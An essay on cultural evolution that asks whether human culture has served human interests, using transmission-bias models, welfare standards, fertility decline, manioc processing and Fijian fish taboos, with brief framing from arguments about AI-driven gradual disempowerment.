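# Was human culture ever aligned with human interests?

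## How culture spreads, and what it would mean for it to serve people

In the study of cultural evolution, culture is information that people get from one another by teaching, learning and imitation. It includes recipes, religions, table manners and opinions about debt. Most of it has rivals. For example, a village can bury its dead or burn them, and a farmer can plant by the moon or by the weather forecast. A *cultural variant* is an idea, practice, norm or value that people learn from each other and that has rivals. Its *carriers* are the people who hold it and can pass it on. In the 1970s Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman used mathematics from population genetics to study why some variants gain carriers while others lose them, and the field of cultural evolution grew from their work.

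*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that culture stayed at least somewhat aligned with human interests because it depended on people. Ideas needed living human minds, so an idea that ruined its carriers tended to die out with them. It adds that AI could end that dependence. Critics doubt that culture was ever aligned. One reader, commenting on Jan Kulveit's 2026 essay *Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies*, asked whether the argument would not apply equally to social media, where a platform spreads ideas whether or not their believers are sane or powerful. In 1992, the anthropologist Robert Edgerton had argued that many traditional societies kept customs that plainly harmed them.

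### Whom people copy

Children learn from their parents in vertical transmission, while people learn from their peers in horizontal transmission. Researchers often call learning from unrelated adults, such as teachers, "oblique" transmission. But the most important distinction is between parents and everyone else, and "horizontal" often refers loosely to all learning from non-parents.

The route by which a cultural variant spreads affects what it needs to persist. A food taboo that passes only from parent to child cannot outlast the families that keep it, so it will die out if it starves their children. A taboo that people learn from classmates can spread even if its carriers have no children. Biologists measure a gene's fitness by how well it leaves copies through offspring, while a cultural variant's fitness is how well it gains and keeps carriers. These two measures nearly coincide when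 parents are the only teachers, but diverge once a single teacher can reach hundreds of other people's children.

Testing everything for oneself is slow and sometimes lethal, so people copy others, using cues to decide whom to follow. One cue is success, as when people copy a hunter who brings home meat. But Jiménez and Mesoudi, in *Prestige-biased social learning* (2019), point out that competence is often hard or impossible to judge directly, and people then rely on prestige, meaning how much attention and deference others already give someone. People may also follow the majority. In the technical sense, they conform when they adopt the majority's behavior more often than random copying would produce. If six players in ten use a certain paddle grip, random copying would lead six newcomers in ten to use it, while conformity would lead more of them to, perhaps eight in ten.

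How much does each bias matter? Egozi and Ram (2024), in *Prestige bias in cultural evolutionary dynamics*, built a model in which learners choose a role model one after another. The chance that the next learner picks role model *j* is

[α × S_j + (1 − α) × K_j] / W

where S_j is how successful *j* appears, K_j is the number of learners who have already picked *j*, α is the weight on success (between 0 and 1), and W scales the chances so that they add up to one. Take two role models who look equally successful, each with a score of 1, and set α at one half. The first learner is equally likely to pick either. Whoever gets that first pick then has a two-thirds chance of the next one, and after two picks in a row the chance is three quarters. Nothing about the pair's abilities has changed.

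Under prestige bias, role models who look better still attract more copiers on average, but luck matters more and change is faster. Egozi and Ram compare success bias to natural selection and prestige bias to genetic drift, the random change in gene frequencies that is strongest in small populations. When learners mostly copy people whom others already copy, a variant can take over quickly for reasons unrelated to its merits.

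Laboratory subjects are less gullible than this might suggest. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study of cultural evolution* (Derex, Edmiston et al., 2024) reviews two decades of experiments. Participants used prestige only when it predicted success and they had no direct information about who was succeeding. They also preferred people whose prestige came from the relevant field. Only some participants conformed, and they did so less than would have served them best. Conformity may also matter less outside the laboratory than theorists once assumed. *Norm reinforcement, not conformity or environmental factors* cites modelling in which other mental biases tend to outweigh it. However, subjects in experiments receive a score, whereas people choosing a religion or a child-rearing method get no comparable feedback for years, if ever.

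### Why a catching idea need not be a good one

These shortcuts all save effort, but they also lead learners to copy more than what made the role model worth copying. People may take up a great fisherman's way of growing yams, for example. *Evolutionary ethnobiology and cultural evolution* describes harmful traits as a side effect of this tradeoff, because the habits that let people acquire useful information with little effort also lead them to pick up useless information.

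What spreads also depends on what people find easy to remember and retell. In the experiments that Derex and colleagues review, people passing stories along a chain retained negative information better than positive, and details that fit a stereotype better than details that broke it. A rumour that a stranger poisoned the well therefore has an advantage over the news that the water is fine, whether or not the rumour is true.

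The cleanest demonstration concerns medicine. Tanaka, Kendal and Laland (2009), in *From Traditional Medicine to Witchcraft*, modelled how home remedies spread. A sick person tries a remedy, other sick people see it and some of them take it up. The sick person stops demonstrating the remedy on recovering, on giving up on it, or on dying. Observers do not judge whether the remedy works, since that is hard to tell from outside (perhaps the patient would have recovered anyway). Users do judge, and they abandon bad remedies faster than good ones. In the simplest version, a remedy's cultural fitness is its number of converts per demonstrator:

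converts = conversion rate ÷ (recovery rate + abandonment rate + death rate)

Anything that ends the demonstration, including recovery, reduces the number of converts a remedy gains. With the model's default of twelve converts per year of sickness, a useless remedy that leaves the patient ill for the usual two months gains two converts, while one that cures in two weeks gains about half a convert on average. These figures leave out deaths and abandonment. Abandonment favours effective remedies, so fitness typically rises with efficacy and then falls. But if people are persistent enough, the fittest remedy can be one that prevents recovery.

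In this model, the remedy spreads because the people using it keep using it for longer where others can see and copy them. No one in the model is stupid or malicious, and no one copies in a biased way.

In the same model, effective treatments usually outcompete ineffective ones if people go on recommending a remedy once they are well, or if the illness keeps coming back, giving healthy survivors repeated chances to demonstrate the remedy. Medicine may also be an unusually bad case. *How Feedback Biases Give Ineffective Medical Treatments a Good Reputation* treats the prevalence of poor treatments as an anomaly, because culturally acquired information is generally reliable in other domains and our species owes much of its success to it. Derex and colleagues report that groups can improve a technology by selectively copying what succeeded, without anyone understanding why the improvements work.

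So selection for spreading sometimes produces benefit, mainly when the people deciding what to copy or keep can see the benefit. People can find out the same afternoon whether a canoe leaks, so one would expect culture to be good at making canoes. The effects of a diet might take forty years to appear, and people never get to check a theory of the afterlife.

### Four ways to keep score

Saying that culture serves people takes a standard of service, and writers on the subject use at least four, often without saying which.

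Evolutionary researchers usually judge culture by *genetic fitness*. They call a variant *maladaptive* if it lowers its carriers' fitness, regardless of its effect on their happiness. This standard is useful because descendants can be counted. But hardly anyone lives for genetic fitness, or would consider a culture successful because it maximised it. A norm under which men raid the next valley for wives, for example, might do very well by this standard.

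*Satisfaction of wants* is the usual standard in economics, and Kulveit and colleagues adopt it. They count a system as aligned to the extent that it gives people what they want, individually or collectively. They claim that today's societal systems broadly do this, but they do not claim that those systems are just. An advantage of this standard is that it leaves the judgement to the people concerned rather than to an outside expert. But people can want things because they have false information, and they can want harm to come to their neighbours. Worse, they learn many of their wants from the culture being judged.

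*Experienced welfare* is a measure of how life feels to the person living it. Jeremy Bentham held a version of this idea, and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman revived it in the 1990s under the name "experienced utility". It includes misery that people have come to accept as normal, at least if they report it. Robert Nozick made the classic objection in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined a machine that would give you any experiences you liked while you floated in a tank. Many people would refuse to plug in, which suggests that they care about more than how things feel.

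*Endorsement after informed reflection* is a test of what people would approve of if they knew the facts and thought them through. Philosophers such as Richard Brandt and Peter Railton developed accounts of this kind. The test handles wants that rest on error well, but nobody can run it. Reflection also needs a starting point, and two people who learn the same facts in a different order might reach different answers.

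The choice of standard matters for the dispute about AI. In the discussion under his essay, Kulveit lists ways that culture might go wrong. In one, people become convinced that it is philosophically sound to enter an experience machine and stop caring about the outside world. By hypothesis, these people want to plug in, and they feel wonderful once they have, so the outcome is good judged by their wants or their experience. It is a disaster only by the standard of reflection, fitness, or the wants they had before someone persuaded them. A definition based on what people want does not support Kulveit's conclusion unless he also says which wants count.

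### Whose interests

The interests covered by "individually or collectively" can conflict. A norm of dying bravely in battle can be excellent for a tribe and terrible for its young men. *Designing cultural multilevel selection research for sustainability science* describes how a practice can spread because it helps the group that holds it survive and grow, or through social learning whether or not it is good for the carrier, much as a virus does. A practice can spread in either way even if it harms the individuals who follow it.

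The conflict can also run the other way, when values serve each person individually but leave everybody worse off. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) describes societies in which low trust and favouritism towards one's own people are reasonable responses to a predatory state. Given what everyone else is doing, an official who refuses to hire his cousin merely loses out. Over time people come to see nepotism as a duty and bribery as prudence, and those values help to keep the predatory state in place.

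Later generations are in an even weaker position, because they cannot refuse a practice, argue against it or leave. A way of farming that feeds three generations well but ruins the soil for the fourth will look successful for its first hundred years, and the fourth generation will have learned from the first three what to expect from a field.

### Wants that culture made

That last point, which Sahoo (2026) calls the reflexivity problem in *Memetic Capture*, is the hardest problem in the whole subject. People notice when they lose a job, but they may not notice when their culture has drifted away from what is good for them, because culture supplies the preferences they would use to notice. Sahoo writes about AI, but the problem is much older. It also weakens the obvious reply to Kulveit, that people with money and votes can protect themselves. *Why You Don’t Believe in Xhosa Prophecies* argues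 that neither helps if somebody can hijack what you want to spend the money on.

Philosophers had worked on this for decades. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster used the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour to criticize the kind of utilitarianism that adds up satisfied wants. On that view, keeping the fox from grapes he doesn't want does him no harm, and a society could raise its score by training people to want very little. Elster did not think every adjustment to circumstances was suspect. A Stoic who deliberately trains himself out of a craving differs from the fox, whose preference changes without his noticing. Elster also proposed a partial check. If someone is free both to do a thing and not to do it, necessity cannot explain what they want, though it might if they had never had the choice.

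Amartya Sen's *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985) discusses a survey from near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. In it, 48.5% of widowers reported being ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of widows. Widows in Bengal had notoriously hard lives, and Sen did not believe they were healthier. They had learned not to expect or complain about much. This is a problem for experienced welfare as well as for the satisfaction of wants, because experienced welfare is usually measured by asking people how they are.

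Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), describes a woman named Jayamma who carried bricks at a kiln in Kerala for most of her life. Only men moved up to better-paid work, and Jayamma accepted this as the way things were. Nussbaum, like Sen, looks beyond what people want to what they are able to do and be, such as whether they can live a normal lifespan, get an education, leave the house safely and take part in politics. Nussbaum lists ten of these capabilities, while Sen prefers to leave the list to public discussion.

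The objection to both concerns who decides what goes on the list. People can use a theory that lets outsiders discount what others say they want to justify a great deal of bullying, and the history of missionaries and colonial officials gives plenty of examples. Outsiders may also misread the situation. A woman who goes along with an unfair rule may see that it is unfair but have judged that fighting it would do her too much harm. Her problem is then bad options rather than adapted preferences, and "correcting" her values would not solve it.

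Cultural relativism is the most extreme form of the objection. In 1947 the American Anthropological Association submitted a statement on human rights, drafted largely by Melville Herskovits, which held that standards and values are relative to the culture they come from. This is sound advice for a fieldworker, since strange customs often turn out to have reasons. But as a theory of value it would leave nothing to investigate, because if each culture sets the only standard that applies to it, every culture is aligned by definition.

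Edgerton wrote *Sick Societies* (1992) to challenge a related assumption, common among his colleagues, that a long-standing custom must be useful. He offered three tests of maladaptation, a word he used more broadly than biologists do: a population or its culture fails to survive because of its own beliefs or institutions; enough members become so dissatisfied that the society's viability is at risk; or practices damage people's physical or mental health so badly that they cannot meet their own needs or keep their society running. His cases include the Tasmanians, cut off from Australia by rising seas, who on his reading gave up eating scaly fish and wore little clothing in a cold climate.

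Edgerton seems right that a practice's age doesn't prove it is useful, and the remedy model explains how useless practices can last. But his tests can miss serious harm. A society that kept half its members in quiet misery while still feeding itself would pass all three. The test of discontent would also miss deprived people who don't complain, like Sen's widows.

Because of the reflexivity problem, people saying they are content doesn't settle whether their culture serves them, but the problem is not total. It is hard for any culture to stop people minding hunger, pain or the death of a child. Every society also has more than one set of values, so there are usually dissenters, neighbours and runaways to compare with. The best available evidence is what people do when they gain more options. If they drop a practice as soon as they safely can, that is strong evidence that it didn't serve them,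 whereas keeping it when they know the facts and are free to stop is evidence that it did.

### Small families on all four standards

The worldwide shift to small families is a good test case because it is recent, large and well measured. In the 1960s, women had about five children on average. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* puts the figure at 3.3 for 1990 and about 2.3 for 2024. More than half of all countries are now below 2.1, the level at which a population roughly replaces itself, and South Korea recorded 0.75 in 2024.

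People have fewer children partly because schooling is expensive and a mother with a career gives up more by staying at home. But the norm of small families also spreads from person to person, as Colleran (2016) explains in *The cultural evolution of fertility decline*. Prestigious jobs take years of training that compete with having children, so the people others look up to tend to have few. Teachers pass on the value of education and often have small families themselves. Relatives, who on one account are the most inclined to encourage having children, make up a shrinking share of the people anyone talks to. In one model that Colleran reviews, a preference for few children can spread even against strong natural selection, provided that people learn enough from others besides their parents and conformity to the old norm is weak. Groups that keep to themselves, such as the old-order Anabaptists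 in the United States, have often continued to have large families.

Small families fail by the standard of **genetic fitness**. *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation* lays out a respectable counterargument, that parents in a skilled economy do better by investing heavily in a few children. This would improve genetic fitness only if those children eventually led to more descendants, and Colleran found no evidence that they do. A Swedish study by Anna Goodman, Ilona Koupil and David Lawson (2012) tracked some 14,000 people born between 1915 and 1929 and their descendants. Smaller families produced better-educated and richer descendants, but not more of them. *Ultimate Context of the Termination of Parental Investment* presents research on both sides, so the question is not quite settled. The economist Robin Hanson takes falling fertility as a leading sign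 that culture has drifted away from what is adaptive.

Judged by what people **want**, the result is mixed, and the problem has shifted from having too many children to having too few. The United Nations Population Fund's 2025 report *The Real Fertility Crisis* surveyed about 14,000 people in 14 countries. Nearly one in five expected not to have the number of children they wanted, and 39% said that money had limited or would limit their family. Among respondents over 50, 31% had fewer children than they wanted. But one adult in three had also experienced an unintended pregnancy. In a 2023 Gallup poll, 45% of Americans said the ideal family has three or more children, while American women have about 1.6 on average. Gallup asked about families in general, not respondents' own plans, so the gap overstates the frustration. On the whole, the fall from five or six children to two brought families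 closer to the two or so that people say they want, but the fall from two to one is taking them further away.

Small families do best when judged by **experienced welfare**. Mikko Myrskylä and Rachel Margolis (2014) followed parents in Britain and Germany in the years before and after each birth. Happiness rose around the birth of a first child, rose less around the second, and did not rise around the third. The gains were temporary, so the study doesn't prove that having two children makes life happier than having none. Smaller families also improve welfare because fewer pregnancies mean fewer women die in childbirth. These surveys cannot measure loneliness at eighty in a country with few young people, because hardly anyone has lived through that yet.

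Educated women have fewer children almost everywhere, which suggests that they endorse smaller families on **informed reflection**, since education is about as close as the real world comes to giving people facts and options. But Colleran points out that schooling also puts women for years among teachers and peers who carry the new norm. The pattern is therefore evidence of both reflection and transmission, and nobody has cleanly separated them. The over-50s in the UN survey offer a rough substitute, since hindsight is a kind of reflection. Most of them did not report having had too few children, though a large minority did.

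The answer also depends on whose interests count. A child with one sibling gets more of her parents' time and money than a child with seven, but larger families provide more contributors to the pension system she will one day pay into.

### Doing well by luck and doing well by correction

Some part of culture can meet a stated standard in two different ways. It is *aligned in outcome* if people in fact do well under it, for whatever reason. It is *aligned by mechanism* if something tends to detect harmful variants and counteract them.

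The remedy model shows the difference between having a good remedy and having a way to find better ones. One village might use a good herb only because its founder happened to plant it, and nothing would stop a worse herb from replacing it next year. In another village, people drop remedies that fail them, and the healthy recommend what worked. That village may be using something useless today, but it has a way of improving. An observer who visited each village once would see only the current remedies and would wrongly rank the first village higher.

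Kulveit and colleagues distinguish explicit controls, such as voting and consumer choice, from implicit control, which arises when a system needs human participation to function. Culture is subject to implicit control because people who are dead or ruined can't spread ideas. Sahoo calls this a weak but real guardrail. It does seem weak, because it removes ideas that kill people quickly but not ideas that make them poor, frightened or cruel while leaving them able to talk. It also acts more strongly on ideas that pass from parent to child than on those that pass between strangers.

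People also correct culture by quarrelling, organising, emigrating, passing laws and making fun of their elders. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, objects that the gradual-disempowerment scenarios include feedback that makes things worse but leave out feedback that limits harm, such as political conflict and organised resistance. If that is right, culture has protections beyond the survival of its carriers, and some of them could outlast AI. They would still be open to the worry about captured wants, since people organise only against what they have come to dislike.

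A mechanism also corrects towards a particular standard, which may not be one anybody cares about. For example, Colleran describes a model by Martin Kolk and colleagues in which children faithfully inherit their parents' preferences about family size. Large families eventually take over because they produce more of the next generation. Low fertility lasts only if new ways of living that favour it keep appearing and children keep departing from their parents' views. Given enough generations, this corrective force would restore genetic fitness, whether or not women wanted the extra children.

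## The view that culture serves the people who carry it

The most favourable view of culture is that it serves the people who practise it, because it gives them more useful knowledge than they could discover for themselves. In *The cultural niche*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) argue for this view by looking at what happens to capable people who lack the local culture.

In 1845 Sir John Franklin left Britain to look for the Northwest Passage with two ships, a picked crew and three years of food. The ships got stuck in the ice at King William Island in the Canadian Arctic, and everyone died, mainly of starvation and scurvy. Yet the Netsilik Inuit had lived there for almost a thousand years, and the name of the main harbour means "lots of fat". When Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the island from 1903, he had the Netsilik teach him to make skin clothing, hunt seals and handle dog sleds,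 and his crew survived. Henrich (2023), in *How Culture Made Us Uniquely Human*, describes a similar case in the Panamanian rainforest, where monkeys do well. In 1854, 27 American frontiersmen got lost there and poisoned themselves on the local plants and animals, and six of them died.

Franklin's men were as intelligent as the Inuit and had two years to think. But just to hunt seals in winter, a person has to find a breathing hole under the snow, smell it to check that a seal still uses it, feel out its shape with a curved piece of antler, and hang a bit of down over the opening that will stir when the seal comes up. No one person invented all of this. Researchers call the process behind it *cumulative culture*. *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena* (Derex, 2021) defines it as the passing on and gradual build-up of beneficial modifications. Because the definition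 covers only beneficial modifications, showing that people have cumulative culture doesn't show that most of what they pass on is good for them.

People can also lose this knowledge. In the 1820s an epidemic killed the older members of the Polar Inuit in northwest Greenland, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. For about forty years the group had no kayaks, fish spears or bows. They remembered these things but couldn't make them, and their numbers fell. Around 1862 migrants from Baffin Island arrived with all three. The Polar Inuit adopted them immediately and their population grew. This is unusually clear evidence that a piece of culture served the people who carried it, though the burial custom that contributed to the loss was part of their culture too.

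Boyd and colleagues measure success by survival and reproduction, but starving to death is bad by any standard people might apply to culture. So their argument is strongest for food, clothing and shelter, and gives much less reason to trust a society's marriage rules.

### How to eat a poisonous root

Manioc, or cassava, feeds more than half a billion people in the tropics. Its bitter varieties contain compounds that release cyanide, and Amazonian farmers prefer them because pests leave them alone. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2016), Joseph Henrich describes how Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon make bitter manioc safe to eat. They scrape and grate the roots, then wash the pulp to separate the liquid from the starch and fibre. They boil the liquid into a drink and let the solids stand for two more days before baking them. The work takes about a quarter of a woman's day.

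Grating breaks open the plant's cells, which lets an enzyme in the root reach the compounds and break them down. The cyanide then escapes into the air or drains off with the liquid. Boiling whole roots would be far less work, but the heat disables the enzyme before it has finished breaking down the compounds. A European food-safety review from 2019, *Evaluation of the health risks related to the presence of cyanogenic glycosides*, found that boiling, baking or frying fresh roots usually leaves at least half of the cyanide.

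Henrich argues that a cook who tried the shortcut would think it had worked. *Bitter taste receptors* uses cassava as its main example of how bitterness warns people about toxins, but boiling removes much of the bitterness along with the immediate stomach trouble. The remaining cyanide causes harm over months and years. It can cause konzo, a sudden and permanent paralysis of the legs, and *Children's cognitive impairment associated with cassava cyanide* (2024) describes cognitive harm even in children who never develop konzo. The cook would save hours every day and have no reason to connect her new recipe with a child who was slow at school, so she does better to follow custom than to trust her own experiment.

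People seem inclined to follow custom in this way. In experiments with puzzle boxes, children copy all of an adult's actions, including visibly pointless ones, whereas chimpanzees mostly skip the pointless ones. The chimpanzees open the box more efficiently, but the same approach would be dangerous when preparing manioc, because some of the steps that seem pointless remove cyanide.

A contributor to the forum LessWrong, in *Manioc poisoning in Africa vs. indigenous Amazonian cultures*, doubts that the recipe came from blind copying and thinks it far more likely that people observed carefully, reasoned about causes and taught their children what they had learned. This must be partly right. *Edible flora in pre-Columbian Caribbean coprolites* recounts how early Spanish chroniclers watched Caribbean islanders grate the roots and squeeze out the juice. One chronicler, Gonzalo Fernández de Oviedo,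 reported that islanders drank the raw juice to kill themselves, so they plainly knew about the fast poison. Drying the pulp also had the obvious benefit of making a bread that keeps for a long time. But nobody could easily have seen the slow poison, and protection against it may have been a side effect.

The crop's later history supports both sides. Portuguese ships took manioc to Africa about four centuries ago without the Amazonian processing method. African farmers developed their own methods, but konzo persists in some regions. Outbreaks have often followed drought or war, when hungry families cut the processing short. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* argues that copying without knowing the reasons works only while the situation stays the same. A family that has to drop a step, for example, needs to know which one removes the poison.

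### Fish taboos in Fiji

The best field study of a useful custom is *The evolution of cultural adaptations* (Henrich and Henrich, 2010), which examined food taboos for pregnant and breastfeeding women in three villages on Yasawa Island, Fiji. Large reef fish there can carry ciguatera, a toxin that builds up along the food chain and can harm a fetus or pass into breast milk. In a random sample of 60 adults, 58% had suffered fish poisoning at least once.

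The researchers asked mothers about 17 foods. More than 87% said pregnant women must avoid moray eel, barracuda, rock cod, shark and sea turtle, all of which can be toxic. Fewer than 5% named staples such as yams and cassava. They then took detailed histories from 75 women covering 269 pregnancies, and compared how often the same women got fish poisoning at different times of life.

| Period | Poisonings per woman per year |
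|---|---|
| Neither pregnant nor breastfeeding | 0.070 |
| Whole of pregnancy | 0.043 |
| Last 28 weeks of pregnancy | 0.048 |
| Breastfeeding | 0.027 |

Henrich and Henrich put the reduction at 30% during pregnancy and 60% during breastfeeding. The pregnancy figure fits the last 28 weeks, which are a fairer comparison because many women with morning sickness avoid all fish in the first trimester.

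Most women had learned the taboos from mothers, grandmothers or mothers-in-law. Almost a quarter named "wise women", whom the villagers respect for their knowledge of medicine and childbirth, as a source, and fewer than 5% mentioned anything they had experienced or observed themselves. Boyd and colleagues add that the women share the taboos but explain them in quite different ways. Henrich and Henrich argue that families pass on the basic list, while learning from respected women corrects the errors that would otherwise accumulate.

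The same habits of learning produced some useless taboos. About a fifth of the women avoided pork or beef. Some avoided freshwater eels, which are harmless but look like morays. These women also knew the rest of the standard list less well, and had probably filled a gap in what they were taught by generalising from morays to freshwater eels.

Henrich and Henrich say their figures don't prove that the taboos caused the drop in poisoning. Nearly everyone kept the main taboos, so there was no group of rule-breakers to compare with, and the histories relied on memory. The drop was also largest during breastfeeding, when most women no longer avoided turtle and only a slim majority avoided shark. The researchers suggest that women may tolerate toxins better after giving birth, but something else about those years could also be protecting them.

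It is also unclear how such a custom could arise. On these figures, the lower rate during pregnancy prevents roughly one poisoning for every fourteen women across all their pregnancies. No woman could notice that effect in her own life, and it would be hard to spot by comparing neighbours. But anyone can notice that barracuda makes people ill, so the taboo could have started with someone who sensibly decided that pregnant women shouldn't take the risk. The study's data can't show whether it began that way or through generations of unplanned selection.

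### Why cheap copying isn't enough

*Does Biology Constrain Culture?* (Rogers, 1988) uses an imaginary animal called the snerdwump to show that the effort saved by copying does not explain the value of culture.

Snerdwumps live in an environment that can be in either of two states, each with its own right behaviour. Say that the right behaviour adds 1 to an animal's fitness and the wrong one subtracts 1. Some snerdwumps work out the right behaviour for themselves, which always succeeds but costs them 0.5, so they gain 0.5 overall. The others copy a random member of the previous generation for free. In each generation there is some chance, *u*, that a disruption resets the environment at random, after which older information is worth nothing on average. If a share *p* of the population copies, a copier can expect to gain

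(1 − p)(1 − u) ÷ [1 − p(1 − u)]

Suppose *u* is 20%. The first copier gains 0.8, while individual learners gain 0.5, so copying spreads. As it does, copiers more often copy other copiers, so their information is older. When half the population copies, a copier gains 0.67. At three quarters, a copier gains 0.5, the same as an individual learner, and natural selection stops favouring copying. The average snerdwump then gains 0.5, the same as before copying evolved.

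Biologists call this result *Rogers' paradox*. *When does selection favor learning from the old?* (2022) found that it survives when the model includes animals of different ages. *Rogers' Paradox Recast and Resolved* (Rendell, Fogarty and Laland, 2009) simulated 6,400 individuals on a grid who copied their neighbours. Copying raised average fitness under some conditions, but under others it spread even though it lowered average fitness below what individual learning would have achieved.

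In *Critical social learning*, Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda (2007) proposed a solution. Their critical learner copies first, and works things out alone only if the copied behaviour proves unsatisfactory. If every snerdwump in the example above did this, the copied behaviour would still be right nine times out of ten, since disruptions are occasional and half of them leave the old behaviour correct. Only one snerdwump in ten would lose 0.5 by learning alone, so the average gain would rise from 0.5 to 0.95. Enquist and colleagues found that critical learning always beats pure copying. It is also stable unless copying is very inaccurate, copying reduces the gain much more than individual learning does, or the environment changes very fast.

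Boyd and colleagues describe other ways for culture to raise average fitness. People can rely on their own judgement when the evidence is clear and copy when it isn't. They can copy a decent bow and improve it, which is easier than designing one from scratch. Or they can copy whoever's bow shoots farthest. In each case somebody improves or selects the information as it passes from person to person.

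Critical learning helps only if individuals can tell when a behaviour doesn't suit the environment, and Rendell and colleagues assume that they can. Without that ability, a critical learner is an ordinary copier, and Rogers' result applies. Enquist and Ghirlanda (2007), in *Evolution of imitation does not explain the origin of human cumulative culture*, reached a similar conclusion from a model with many cultural traits. In this model, harmful traits accumulate alongside useful ones, and culture becomes adaptive only if people can identify the harmful ones and discard them. Enquist and Ghirlanda call this "adaptive filtering".

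### Better wheels, with or without better theories

In 2019 Maxime Derex and three colleagues tested how much people need to understand in order to filter. They asked students in Lille to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible. Each of the wheel's four spokes had a sliding weight, and each student had five attempts to position the weights. The students worked in 14 chains of five, and each new student saw the previous student's last two designs and their speeds.

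Average speed rose from about 124 metres an hour for the first students in the chains to 146 for the last, close to the maximum of 154. On a ten-question test of which of two wheels would be faster, the first students averaged 4.6 correct answers and the last about 4.5. In another 14 chains, students could also pass on a written theory, and their wheels got no faster. Most theories were irrelevant or covered only one of the two physical principles involved, and students who received a partial theory neglected the other principle.

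François Osiurak and colleagues in Lyon ran their own version and concluded that technical reasoning does matter. Högberg, Lombard and colleagues then ran a third version with 90 participants in Gothenburg, reported in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (2024). Wheel speeds rose again, but so did the quality of participants' written theories over the first four generations, and better theories were associated with faster wheels. Scores on the Lille team's test were unrelated to either. Högberg and colleagues think the test was flawed, because participants practised building wheels but then had to answer questions about comparing them. The Lille result therefore shows that people can improve a device without understanding it well, but it probably doesn't show that they learn nothing.

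In all three experiments, every participant learned within about a minute how well a design had done. This quick feedback is the most important feature of the experiments for the question of whether culture serves people, because nobody has run a version in which the result arrives twenty years later.

Real inventions can develop the same way when the feedback is this good. Hunters in West Greenland couldn't shoot from their kayaks, which veered off course as they took aim. In 1824 a well-known hunter named Jens Reimer fixed a board to his stern to imitate a ship's rudder. It was noisy and kept coming loose. Younger men copied it anyway, but badly, and hid their boards below the waterline out of embarrassment. The hidden boards turned out to hold the kayak steady, and over the next fifty years hunters refined them into a proper keel.

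### Choosing what seems to work

Culture can also benefit people because they choose what suits them. The anthropologist Manvir Singh argues in *Subjective selection and the evolution of complex culture* (2022) that people keep and pass on whatever seems to help them reach goals such as catching fish, curing a child or bringing rain. Over time, they shape it into forms that seem to work better. Singh uses this process to explain both spears and shamanism.

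This account gives people more credit than one based on copying the successful, but they still select practices that appear to work. A spear that appears to work usually does, but a rain ritual can appear to work without having any effect, because people hold it when rain is overdue and rain usually comes eventually. In a study by Cristine Legare and André Souza (2012), Brazilians judged *simpatias*, ritual recipes for problems such as asthma or a bad habit, more likely to work if they had more steps and more repetition. Selection on that basis could make a ritual more elaborate over centuries even if it never cured anyone.

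The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier is more optimistic, arguing in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are hard to fool. He says they compare a claim with what they already believe, ask whether the speaker is competent and has a reason to lie, and want better arguments for more surprising claims. He cites an analysis by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2018) of 49 field experiments on American election campaigning, in which contacting voters had an average effect of about zero on which candidate they chose in general elections. Mercier also argues that many false beliefs have little influence on what people do. In 2016 many Americans said they believed child abusers were operating out of a Washington pizzeria. One man went there with a gun, but nearly all the others carried on as normal.

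Mercier makes a good case that people are hard to manipulate. But the vigilance he describes protects people against liars and fools, who are not the source of most bad customs. A mother who teaches her daughter a useless taboo passes every test Mercier describes, because she is sincere, sensible about most things and on her daughter's side.

*Food taboo practices among pregnant women in Deder town, Eastern Ethiopia, 2024* cites studies from Asia and Africa in which pregnant women gave up eggs, milk, fruit and other nutritious foods because of taboos, and it links such taboos to undernourished mothers and babies. In *Food Taboos and Cultural Beliefs Influence Food Choice and Dietary Preferences*, women in South Africa's Eastern Cape said they had seen for themselves that breaking the taboos did harm. They blamed ringworm and weak immunity in local children on mothers who had eaten fish, potatoes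 or peaches while pregnant. Nobody has established any such link, but children often get ringworm, so a woman who expects the connection will see cases that seem to confirm it.

The reasons people give for a taboo don't show whether it is useful. According to *Antenatal Food Avoidances in Madagascar Suggest an Evolutionary Link* (2025), fishing communities in Madagascar associate eating moray eel during pregnancy with witchcraft, but the taboo may still protect them from a real danger.

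### What people can filter, and what they can't

The favourable view therefore holds best where a failure shows up quickly and has an obvious cause. Bows, kayaks and seal hunting meet these conditions and provide most of the view's best examples. The view also holds better where the person harmed by a failure can change the practice. This is true of a Tukanoan cook, who eats the manioc she prepares, but not of a fetus affected by its mother's diet.

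Teaching can improve poor feedback. *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* (2025), which reconstructs how human learning changed over the last 3.3 million years, argues that trial and error works best within arrangements such as apprenticeship. A master can warn a novice years in advance that a joint will fail. But this helps only in crafts where masters have seen such failures. That experience is hard to get in medicine, where ineffective remedies can spread widely.

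Some practices with slow, hidden benefits spread anyway, perhaps because they also have visible ones. Traditional cooks in the Americas add wood ash to maize, which releases niacin and so prevents pellagra, a disease that causes sores, dementia and death. Henrich reports that when researchers asked the cooks why they did this, they said it was just their custom. But the alkali in the ash also loosens the hulls and helps the meal hold together as dough, which a cook can see the same day. People who took up maize without the custom did not easily learn from everyday experience how to prevent the disease. Pellagra killed many thousands of people in the American South in the early twentieth century, and many doctors thought it was an infection. In 1915 Joseph Goldberger put eleven volunteers at a Mississippi prison farm on a diet based largely on maize, and within months six of them showed signs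 of pellagra.

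## The view that ideas spread for their own sake

A custom can spread even when people can't tell whether it helps them, and some of its features may help it spread. The biologist Richard Dawkins (1976) built a general theory on this point in *The Selfish Gene*. He argued that a cultural trait may have evolved as it did "simply because it is advantageous to itself", whereas his colleagues usually explained religion or ritual by some advantage to people's genes.

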